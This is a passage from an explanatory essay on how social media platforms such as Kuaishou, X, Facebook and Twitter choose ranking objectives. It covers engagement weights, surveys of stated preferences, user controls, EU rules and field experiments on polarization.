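| Watches long enough for an "effective view" | +0.10 |
| Skips it immediately | −0.15 |
| Dislikes it | −0.25 |

If someone watches a video to the end and then presses "dislike", the penalty exactly cancels the 0.25 in rewards for viewing and finishing, so the system treats the episode as neither good nor bad. It was arguably bad, because the user lost the time and regretted it, or mildly good, because something held their attention. Hu and colleagues explain that the sizes of the weights add up to one, which makes the scale easy to interpret, but they don't derive the individual values from anything. They also say that confidentiality prevents them from disclosing Kuaishou's full set of rewards.

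A further reward, for variety and novelty, counts only when it agrees with the main reward. Suppose users responded better than average to one set of videos and worse than average to another. Variety can add to the first set's credit, but it can't make up for the below-average response to the second. Hu and colleagues call this step calibration. In adopting it, they chose to put users' immediate reactions ahead of variety whenever the two conflict.

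In a live test on 3% of Kuaishou's traffic, effective views rose by 1.1%, likes by 0.5%, forwards by 1.3% and comments by 3.0%. Comments rose the most, although they have no weight in the published reward. The figures don't include skips or dislikes, the two reactions that the designers chose to penalise.

### X's published weights

X's code provides a different kind of evidence because it contains the weights themselves, so outsiders can follow how they change. Twitter first published its ranking code in 2023, and Elon Musk promised to keep it up to date, but the company never updated it, according to Social Media Today. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that Musk promised in January 2026 to release new versions every four weeks, with notes on the changes. When X published the working weights in August, Keith Coleman, a vice president at the company, said the aim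 was to let people audit and criticise the code, and that X wanted a system people would like, trust and find fair, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*.

Mick, who reads each release with help from Anthropic's Claude, has listed the penalty for a predicted "not interested" in every version since August.

| Release | Penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August | 43.2 | |
| Late September | 47.52 | +10% |
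| Mid-October | 52.272 | +10% |
| Early November | 53.07 | +1.5% |
| Latest | 55.72 | +5% |

Statistical estimates seldom change by exactly 10% twice in a row, so these steps suggest that an engineer is raising the penalty gradually and watching the results. An automatic system with a limit on each step could produce the same pattern. The public code includes the weights but not the objective X uses to set them.

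X has also raised the weight of a like since August, but has left the weights for copying a link and for a report unchanged. A copied link is therefore worth 28 likes instead of 40, and a report cancels about 330 likes instead of 468 when the predicted probabilities are equal.

Some of the latest weights are hard to explain as judgements about value. A mute subtracts 58.8 points and a block only 31.2, although blocking someone is the stronger act. The difference may correct for how often people do each, or for errors in the predictions. A bookmark has a weight of zero, although participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop singled out bookmarking as an action associated with long-term retention. X's engineers may have found that bookmarks add little once everything else is in the formula, or they may be aiming for something other than retention.

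X has also begun to make exceptions, as Facebook did for civic posts. An automatic check labels posts that seem to fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description of the label for replies, "predicted replies are not counted" when such a post is ranked. This responds directly to creators who game the formula, and it separates replies that people want to write from those coaxed out of them. It also gives a lot of influence to the software that applies the label, which has to distinguish bait from ordinary questions to followers. Mick thinks the rule is probably already in force but can't confirm it, because the last switch that controls it isn't in the public code.

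Another rule in the code, which is switched off, would cut the score of a post from a stranger by 70% if it got more than seven reposts for every 100 likes, or unusually many clicks on links. X calls this "negativity". The rule fits the workshop's observation that heavily shared posts tend to be lower quality, but it would also penalise an urgent flood warning that people repost without liking.

### Are commercial incentives the real explanation?

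Someone could accept all of this and still object that platforms choose engagement and retention because they make money from people's attention, not because value is hard to measure. On this view, they would make the same choice even if they had a perfect measure of well-being.

When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell at first, but the loss later became a gain. Facebook's quality terms also eventually increased activity. Neither case shows that a company would accept a permanent loss for its users' benefit. Facebook's change to civic posts may show this, but the size of any loss is unknown, and the company was under heavy political pressure at the time.

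A 2021 Meta document, quoted in a 2023 lawsuit by Massachusetts, compared two ways of letting people hide the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn the setting on, 0.72% did so. When it was on from the start, 35% left it on. According to documents from 2022, young users rarely changed their settings and found it "overwhelming" to adjust their notifications. So Meta knew that its choice of default would largely decide how many people saw like counts. The documents don't by themselves show why it chose the default it did. The same option looks almost fifty times as popular under one default as under the other, so behaviour reveals little about what users want without further assumptions.

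Legal pressure can change such choices quickly. DiResta and Kramer (September 2026) point out in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that Meta had said for years that making its apps much safer and less toxic would break them. Yet it agreed to a set of new features and settings for teenagers when it faced the attorneys general of almost every US state. The article introduces a customisable feed that DiResta built with Jonathan Stray, so she has an interest in showing that feeds are easy to change. New settings for teenagers also aren't a new ranking objective. But it is hard to believe that the lack of a statistical method had held Meta back.

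Incentives are only part of the explanation. Even a company that cared only about profit would want to know which weights maximise long-term retention, and platforms still don't know. Facebook's experiment with fewer quality terms suggests that a firm could harm its business for two years while its monthly figures looked good. Netflix, which depends mainly on subscriptions, has less reason than Facebook to keep people watching for another hour, but it still has to use proxies and decide how much to promote games. The food charity in Pittsburgh had no advertisers and was still unsure how to balance short drives against need.

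The objection is strongest as an account of who makes the choice and what they prefer. Managers who answer to shareholders will tend to pick a ground truth that is good for revenue, and better methods for finding weights will then help them pursue it. Changing their incentives might lead them to pick a different one, but they would still have to decide what to measure. Facebook's experience with MSI suggests that this decision can go wrong even when the stated aim is well-being. The company set out to encourage meaningful contact between people, chose reactions and comments as the signs of it, and three years later stopped counting comments on political posts.

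## What users say when they are asked

A platform that distrusts clicks and comments can ask people which posts they want to see and treat the answers as its ground truth. Economists call such answers stated preferences. In the model of an impulsive and a reflective self, a survey is meant to reach the reflective self. Researchers have asked people about the posts that engagement-based feeds had already picked for them, to see how much difference using stated preferences would make.

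### An audit of Twitter's feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen for each person, and covered the page so that nobody could read them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets of tweets, shuffled together. The main question was whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like this one, with the options "yes", "indifferent" and "no". Participants also judged how the author felt, how the tweet made them feel and, for political tweets, whether the author was hostile to people on the other side. Some people took part more than once, which gave 1,730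 pairs of feeds.

The chronological feed helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom people follow, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in either feed.

Twitter's ranking raised the share of tweets that were hostile to the author's political opponents from 8.5% to 11.6%, or by 0.24 standard deviations. A standard deviation here is the typical spread between different users' chronological feeds. The ranked tweets were also more partisan (by 0.24 standard deviations), expressed more anger (by 0.47) and made readers feel worse about the other side (by 0.17). Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness.

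Participants wanted the tweets in the ranked feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. If "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, the average for political tweets was 0.519 in the chronological feed and 0.465 in the ranked one. The lower average is about what you would get if 60% of answers were "yes" and 13% were "no", so people still wanted most of the political tweets that the ranking chose.

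People spend more time on Twitter with the ranked feed than with a chronological one, so a designer who takes time spent as the ground truth would call the ranking a clear success. But the ranking is barely better than no ranking when judged by these survey answers, and slightly worse for politics.

The answers have weaknesses too. Participants were paid online workers, and 77% of them leaned left. They had about half an hour to give up to 14 answers on each of some twenty tweets, so they could not reflect for long on any of them. Being asked whether a tweet was hostile may also have made them judge it more harshly than they would while scrolling. The findings about the tweets are better supported, because GPT-4 gave similar results when Milli and colleagues had it label the text for anger and hostility.

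### A feed built from the answers

The researchers then simulated a feed based on what people say they want. They ranked the twenty or so tweets that each person had rated, putting "yes" first, then "indifferent", then "no", broke ties at random and kept the top ten. They also tried a variant that took half a point off any tweet hostile to its author's political opponents.

| | Chronological | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostility penalised |
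|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much readers want the tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Tweets hostile to the author's opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Anger in the tweets (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |

The large gain in the top row is expected, since the researchers sorted the tweets by that answer. The drop in hostility is more informative, because sorting by users' stated preferences removed most of the extra hostility that Twitter's ranking had added, even though nobody had asked users to avoid it.

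But nearly all of the reduction came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents made up about 34% of the political tweets in Twitter's feed and 33% of those in the stated-preference feed. The stated-preference feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side. Compared with the chronological feed, it made readers feel slightly worse about their opponents. This is the externality problem again, because readers' answers reflect their own preferences but not those of the people they enjoy seeing insulted.

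With the half-point penalty, the share of political tweets that attacked the reader's opponents fell to 17%, and readers' satisfaction did not fall. An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose someone says "yes" to 14 tweets, six of them hostile. If ties are broken at random, a feed of ten tweets will include about four hostile ones. With the penalty, the eight friendly tweets come first, followed by two hostile ones. The person wanted all ten, because a hostile tweet with a "yes" still scores 0.5, which ranks it above every tweet to which the person was indifferent.

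The penalty appears not to reduce satisfaction because the question had only three possible answers. If people had rated tweets from 0 to 100, few tweets would have tied, and a rule for breaking ties would have changed little. To cut hostility by the same amount, Milli and colleagues would have had to decide how many points of satisfaction to give up. Someone who liked the hostile tweets best may have been less satisfied under the penalty, but the answers could not show this because "yes" was the strongest one available.

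The penalty on hostility also reflects a goal that the researchers added. They could have used the same rule to favour accurate tweets or local news. They compare this approach to an earlier proposal for "societal objective functions", which rank posts partly by their expected effect on society. Many people would support reducing hostility, but that goal didn't come from participants' answers about what they wanted to see.

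The simulation could only reorder about twenty tweets, and Twitter had picked around half of them for engagement. Readers might welcome civil tweets from the other side if a platform searched its whole pool for them. Also, nobody scrolled through the simulated feeds, whereas the Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested alternative rankings on real users.

### Friends' posts on Facebook

Stated preferences had the opposite effect on favouritism in an earlier audit of Facebook. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argued that people favour their own group more when they act quickly, so an algorithm that learns from quick actions will pick up favouritism that its users don't want.

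Researchers interviewed 662 American Facebook users by video call. Each user shared their screen and rated the friends' posts that appeared among the first 60 items in their News Feed, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). The interviewers noted each friend's apparent race. When two posts had the same rating, Facebook ranked the one by a friend of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. In a comparison of Hindus and Muslims among 200 users in India, the gap was 1.11 places.

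Those gaps are small in a list of 60. But in the American sample, posts by people of the user's own race that were rated in the lowest quarter still ranked above other people's posts that were rated in the next quarter up. So the ranking can't have followed users' ratings very closely.

The ratings hardly differed between groups, so a feed that followed them would have favoured users' own groups less than Facebook's did. People may have hidden their prejudices from the interviewers, but this would have been difficult because they would have had to keep a running tally of their ratings for each group. When the researchers asked 50 participants what the study was about, none mentioned race.

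Agan and colleagues tested the effect of haste more directly in a laboratory experiment, where people chose films recommended by strangers whose names were randomly assigned. Participants who had to hurry favoured recommenders from their own group more, and an algorithm trained on their choices was more biased than one trained on unhurried choices. The researchers also examined "People You May Know", Facebook's list of suggested friends, because users say they think harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. They detected no bias there, but that comparison is weaker because participants rated how familiar each suggested person was, not how much they wanted to see them.

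Milli and colleagues suggest that the two audits disagree because favouring one's own political side is partly deliberate. Another difference is that a friend's race has little bearing on what is in a holiday photo, while a political opponent's tweet is often unwelcome because of its content. Whether surveys reduce favouritism seems to depend on the kind of group, so a platform can't assume that users will show less of it in their considered answers than in their clicks.

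### What people care about and what X promotes

A person's general values may be steadier than their opinion of one tweet. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American users of X with those expressed in their feeds in September and October 2024. The study used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes tradition, caring and the protection of nature. A language model trained on people's annotations estimated which values each post expressed. The researchers then measured which values made a post from an account the user followed more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

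For each person, they compared two rankings of the 19 values, one by importance to that person and the other by how strongly X's algorithm promoted them. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302. The average correlation between people's values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.150.

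| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values users thought it promoted | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The algorithm tended to promote posts about tradition, security and following rules, and to demote posts about caring and concern for others. The gap between the parties appeared again in a second study, but this time the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive, at 0.037.

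The bottom three rows suggest an explanation. People like and repost what fits their values, but they also reply to argue. X gave predicted replies much more weight than likes, so its algorithm may have learned to show users more posts they would argue with. Epstein and colleagues say that future work must test this causally. Their evidence on replies is also limited. They had value labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these were replies if the proportion was the same as in engagement overall (6.8%).

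Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, partly confirmed the explanation in a response reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He wrote that the predictor of replies had been the biggest cause of "ragebait", and that X had recently strengthened it for friends' posts, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X's engineers, who had already decided that replies were valuable, have now decided that replies to friends are more valuable. Bier gave no data, and the study predates the change.

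Even a perfect match with users' values might not be a good goal. Someone who cares about nature may want to read an oil company's plans, even though they express quite different values. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds matched to people's values could become "value echo chambers", a prospect he called scary. But he suspects that many people want to see a diverse set of posts.

The study also found that both Democrats and Republicans thought the algorithm was closer to their values than it was, which is a reason not to ask people about their feed as a whole. Questions about individual posts may avoid this error, since people can look at the post while they answer.

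### From a few answers to every user

An item-level survey is a question about one particular post or video. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already used them. One advantage over engagement data is that a platform can choose at random whom to ask and about what, whereas a small share of users produces most of the clicks and comments, and creators can game both. But people answer far too few surveys for platforms to rank anyone's feed directly from the answers, so platforms rank by predicted answers.

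One platform reported that its predictions typically correlate at about 0.2 with the real answers, though better results are possible in some cases. This correlation is weak. If predictions and answers are both normally distributed, a model comparing two posts for one user will identify the one the user would rate higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Weak predictions can still be useful when there are thousands of candidate posts. Under the same assumptions, the top 1% of posts by predicted answer would get real answers about half a standard deviation above average. That would be a worthwhile improvement to a feed, even though the model would often be wrong about individual posts. However, the predicted answers for those posts would be 2.7 standard deviations above average, so a designer who assumed the real answers would be equally far above average would expect five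 times the improvement.

A model can also predict opinions of cat videos better than opinions of political posts, or work better for some users than for others. This affects the tradeoff between topics. If a model can't distinguish good political posts from bad ones, it will give them all middling scores, and the best of them will rank below cat videos that it confidently predicts people will like. Platform representatives at the workshop thought they might need to collect extra answers on the topics and from the users that their models predict badly.

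Agan and colleagues propose using the few survey answers to correct predictions of clicks. For example, a click model might score a cooking video at 0.5 and a celebrity quarrel at 0.7. If surveys show that people rate cooking videos 0.1 higher than their clicks suggest, and quarrels 0.2 lower, the corrected scores are 0.6 and 0.5. The platform only has to learn which kinds of content people click on too much or too little, not which groups its users are biased against. But subtracting clicks from ratings requires a common scale, which the data don't provide.

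### Choosing the question

People's answers depend on how a question is worded. Participants at the workshop had often seen answers change when a survey asked whether a post would anger people in general instead of whether it angered the user, or whether it was good for the world instead of whether the user liked it. Someone can enjoy a cruel joke and still think the world would be better without it. Both answers are valid, so a designer has to decide whether the feed should reflect what people enjoy or what they approve of.

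Rating scales also cause problems. When a scale has five points, most people choose one of the top two, and they may consider almost anything they finish watching "worth your time". YouTube once offered the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", with one option for bad videos and four for good ones. This scale is sensible if the aim is to find excellent videos, but users have to give a dull video and a harmful one the same rating.

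Platforms also test questions to see which agree with the measures of quality they already use. Former Facebook employees cited by Cunningham and colleagues say the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. According to an internal document, the question was meant to support models for demoting posts that gave people unwanted experiences.

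A company has good reasons to prefer survey questions whose answers agree with an independent measure. A question that people answer at random is useless, and agreement is evidence that the answers mean something. Facebook's researchers also learned from this approach, for example, that the posts with the widest reach were less likely than average to be "good for the world". But if a company tries twenty questions and keeps the one that agrees with its own definition of quality, it has in effect chosen what the answers will favour, even though users answer sincerely. The answers then can't serve as independent support for that definition. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can look for an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change.

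Survey-based ranking can still have good effects. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to its "worth your time" question to the ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though not all of the models did. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

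A teenager may find an evening unbearable because of the comments under her photo, even if each one is only mildly unkind. To capture experiences that don't come from any single post, Meta ran a regular survey, called TRIPS, about what people had experienced over the past seven days, including bullying, nudity and misinformation. The survey can detect harms that classifiers miss, because a classifier can't distinguish a close friend's remark from one made by someone who has harassed the user for months. In 2020 Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe but no less common, and someone had to decide whether that counted as progress.

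### A video ranker trained on questionnaires

Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video platform, has gone further than most platforms in building users' answers into its ranking. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes a box at the bottom of the screen with the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" without leaving the video.

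The box appears on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of the people who see it respond, so the company gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. The box appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so that they have seen enough to judge it. This is reasonable, but it excludes the people who dislike a video most and leave at once.

If engineers simply mixed these answers into the training data, the vastly more numerous clicks and views would drown them out. Kuaishou's engineers gave the answers their own small set of parameters, which ordinary behaviour can't overwrite. One part of the model learns to predict satisfaction, and the main ranker then learns to agree with it, using a version of direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on people's preferences. Training minimises a sum of three errors:

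total error = behaviour error + λ₁ × questionnaire error + λ₂ × alignment error

The first term is large when the ranker mispredicts which videos users prefer, as judged by their behaviour. The second is large when the satisfaction model mispredicts users' answers, and the third when the main ranker disagrees with the order those answers imply. The engineers still set the relative weight of behaviour and answers by choosing λ₁ and λ₂. Because the behaviour term remains, users' answers correct the old ground truth rather than replace it.

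The company tested the system for seven days on 5.1% of its traffic in two settings.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Forwards | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Comments | +0.18% | +0.98% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

Satisfaction and engagement rose together, so Kuaishou didn't yet have to choose between them. Platforms that rank mostly by behaviour may have many such improvements available. But this result can't show what Kuaishou would do if satisfaction rose and watch time fell, when it would have to decide which one to treat as the real measure of value. Seven days is also too short to reveal a reversal like YouTube's, where demoting tabloid-style videos still looked like a mistake after three weeks and like a success only after three months.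 Satisfaction was measured with the same questionnaire that the engineers used to train the system, so a separate measure, such as interviews or a differently worded survey, would be better evidence that people were more satisfied.

### Letting users set their own feed

A platform can give users controls instead of asking them what they want and interpreting the answers. Users might mute a topic, ask for less of something or switch to a chronological feed. This seems to be the most direct way to avoid relying on the designer's judgement, because each person makes the tradeoff for themselves and bears the consequences.

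The main difficulty is that few people use controls. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of their users used any control other than following accounts. At Twitter, between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the ranked feed. One platform increased use of a control as much as tenfold by making it easier to find, so low use doesn't prove that people are content. They may not know the control exists, or may not think it worth the effort.

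According to Meta's figures, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to opt in, and 35% kept them hidden when hiding was the default. If the two groups were similar, about 65% cared enough to bring the counts back, fewer than 1% cared enough to hide them, and the remaining 34% kept whatever they were given. So a company that sets the default is choosing for roughly a third of its users. Hiding the counts would also annoy many others, at least briefly.

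Evidence about well-being doesn't settle which default is right. An internal Instagram study found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being. A company could reasonably hide the counts because of this small benefit, or display them because two-thirds of users have shown that they want to see them.

Controls can improve the feeds of people who never use them. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on small signs of dislike, such as pressing the X in the corner of a post, and added its predictions to the ranking. People's ratings on the "worth your time" survey rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%. But once a control affects other people's feeds, some users use it strategically, for example by reporting posts from a rival group. Some platforms have responded by limiting how much any one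 person's reports can count. The control then works much like a vote, and somebody has to decide how much weight each vote gets.

More ambitious controls let people set the weights themselves. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a feed in which users choose how much they want to see of different values, and the software combines these weights with an estimate of the values each post expresses. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could create feeds that reflected the values they wanted, and these differed greatly from engagement-based feeds. A slider for "caring" is much easier to understand than a weight for copied links. But the researchers still had to choose the list of values and the model that recognises them. People in an experiment also have a reason to try a new control that ordinary users may not have.

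In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer some control. Article 27 requires them to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommenders and any options for changing them, according to DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*. The text of the law, in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, also requires them to explain why some parameters matter more than others. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch at any time, and the control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface that shows the ranked content. Under Article 38, very large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data such as a user's past behaviour.

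These rules let people choose between feeds that the platform has designed. For someone who likes personal recommendations but wants to see fewer arguments, the only alternative may be a feed with no personalisation. The duty to explain relative importance comes closer to addressing the weights, but its wording doesn't require platforms to publish them, as X has done, or to let users change them.

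Campaigners have also challenged how platforms carry out these duties. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organisation, published a complaint against Meta, and EDRi's *DSA complaint Youtube* (2026) relies on the same two articles against YouTube. Both complaints cite the duty to make the options easy to reach. That duty matters a great deal if making a control easier to find can increase its use tenfold.

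The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) advises platforms to present feed options equally and not to nudge people towards the one that uses profiling. A platform could do this by asking everyone to choose a feed when they first open the app. It would still have to decide which feeds to put on that screen, what to call them, and what to show people who close it without choosing.

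## What field experiments with other objectives found

Users can't easily say how months of using a feed affect them, though they can say whether they want to see a particular post. To measure those effects, researchers have to change some users' real feeds, leave a comparison group's feeds alone and survey both groups later. Several such experiments have measured affective polarization, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

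None of the best-known experiments detectably changed polarization. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for about three months, and the first results came out in 2023. One experiment switched people to a chronological feed, one removed reshared posts, and one cut what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

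### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues considered changes like these too diffuse. A chronological feed, for instance, contains whatever people have just posted, hostile or not. So they targeted hostile posts directly, in an experiment that *Science* published in 2025.

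In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X completed the ten-day study. All identified as Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were political. For the first three days, a browser extension only recorded what they saw. For the next seven, it sent the posts in their feeds to a language model, which checked the political ones for eight things: partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance, opposition to bipartisanship, biased evaluation of political facts, and support for undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates or partisan violence. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. About a third of political posts were hostile, or roughly a tenth of all posts in the feeds.

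Each participant was in one of two experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer. In the second, it added about 11 hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds and matched to the reader's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. All the measures below run from 0 to 100, and the brackets contain 95% intervals, the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well.

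| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| The same, asked within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

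Two of these intervals come close to zero. But opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects, which is harder to attribute to chance than either result alone. About three-quarters of participants noticed no difference in their feeds, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects on mood had disappeared by the final survey.

Adding a few hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing nearly all of them, possibly because the added posts took the reader's side, while the removed ones included attacks from both sides. The intervals are too wide to support further conclusions.

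Neither change had a statistically significant effect on time spent, visits, likes or reposts, and Piccardi and colleagues concluded that any effect was probably small. The figures in the 2024 version of the paper support this only weakly. When hostile posts were moved down, people liked 4.15% of posts, against 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, against 0.74%. The rate was about a sixth lower for likes and more than a third lower for reposts, but the experiment was too small to show whether these differences were real or due to chance.

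### Five algorithms on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tried the same technique on more people, for longer, and with several objectives. Jonathan Stray, who led it, was also first author of the 2022 paper on building human values into recommenders. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit who kept a browser extension installed for at least a week between late summer 2024 and early 2025. The researchers left the platforms' own ranking in place for two-sevenths of the people they enrolled and assigned the rest to one of five alternatives. Three of the alternatives came from a competition judged by academics, and the organisers picked the other two.

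Uprank Bridging reorders posts and comments using classifiers built by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. "Bridging" content is meant to improve relations between groups that disagree. The algorithm averages scores for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.

Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic starts from the same average and subtracts points for unwelcome content:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

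"Persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation, and "toxicity" also includes insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. This is a value function with fifteen weights set by hand. Full marks for compassion add 0.167 and full marks for insult subtract 0.125, so a post with full marks for both gains slightly overall, unless the classifiers also mark it as toxic, which they probably would.

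Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of a user's posts with ones that break political stereotypes, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It also looks for posts that users would disagree with from sources they usually agree with, and the reverse.

Diverse Approval replaces posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicts both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging. A post needs a predicted rating of at least 3 out of 5 for each side, and its score is the lower of the two ratings.

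Add News inserts posts from 95 news outlets that two rating services consider reliable. These posts make up at most 15% of what a user sees in a day. Half come from moderate outlets, a quarter from left-leaning outlets and a quarter from right-leaning outlets.

### Less polarization, worse experiences

Before starting, the researchers registered ten main outcomes and a plan to pool the five algorithms. They later merged two of the outcomes, which drew on the same questionnaire. The table gives the pooled effects on the survey measures in standard deviations, with intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

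| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Quality of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| Empathy with the other party | +0.012 | −0.043 to 0.067 |
| Well-being | −0.003 | −0.040 to 0.034 |
| Support for partisan violence | +0.020 | −0.015 to 0.055 |
| Belief that the other party supports violence | +0.018 | −0.035 to 0.071 |
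| News knowledge | −0.024 | −0.114 to 0.066 |
| Trust in people generally (a secondary outcome) | +0.062 | 0.005 to 0.119 |

On the thermometer, the gap between the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40 to 38.5. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so this would reverse about two and a half years of growth. The thermometer result alone is not quite statistically significant, with an interval from −3.0 to +0.1. The result for the broader index, which also measures how comfortable people are having friends in each party, is statistically significant.

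With so many outcomes, one or two may look significant by chance. After a strict correction for the eight in the table, only the worsening of users' experiences would remain statistically significant. Still, all five algorithms were estimated to reduce polarization, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect in the same direction. The reduction is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that users had worse experiences.

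The index of experiences combines four questions: whether people felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, came across something that affected them negatively, and saw content they thought was bad for the world. The algorithms differed more on this index than on polarization.

| Algorithm | Polarization (95% interval) | Experiences | Minutes a day, all three platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
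| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.025 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.064 | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.010 | −0.30 |
| Add News | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.068 | −0.03 |

Only Add News and Challenging Stereotypes clearly made experiences worse. Both added posts to people's feeds from accounts they didn't follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that political news is often unpleasant and that Challenging Stereotypes may have pushed out posts people valued. Add News was meant to make people better informed, but it had no detectable effect on how well they could tell real headlines from false ones.

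### What it cost in time

Across the five algorithms, Stray and colleagues report that daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. They take this as evidence that platforms can reduce polarization without sacrificing engagement. Total time fell by 0.19 minutes, with an interval from −0.40 to +0.03. That is about 2% of the roughly 8.5 minutes a day people spent on the three sites in the browser, and the data are compatible with a fall of nearly 5%.

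These numbers are small when measured in minutes, but the loss on Facebook was roughly 7% of the average time spent there, and engineers at Pinterest and Netflix considered gains of less than one percent worth reporting.

The headline figures for time may also not represent all five algorithms, because they are almost identical to the ones the paper gives for the two Jigsaw-based algorithms alone. The five separate estimates for X average about +0.13 minutes, not the headline +0.32, and Diverse Approval cut time there by half a minute. This is probably because the other three algorithms started a month later, which left few people in the control group whom the statistical method could match with their users. Some of the algorithms may therefore have increased time on X while others did not.

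The negative effects also differed by party affiliation. Participants who neither identified as Democrats nor leaned that way spent 0.69 fewer minutes a day on the three platforms, while Democrats' time hardly changed. The quality of experiences declined more among Democrats. These subgroup comparisons are easier to get wrong than the main results, but a small average effect may be larger for some people.

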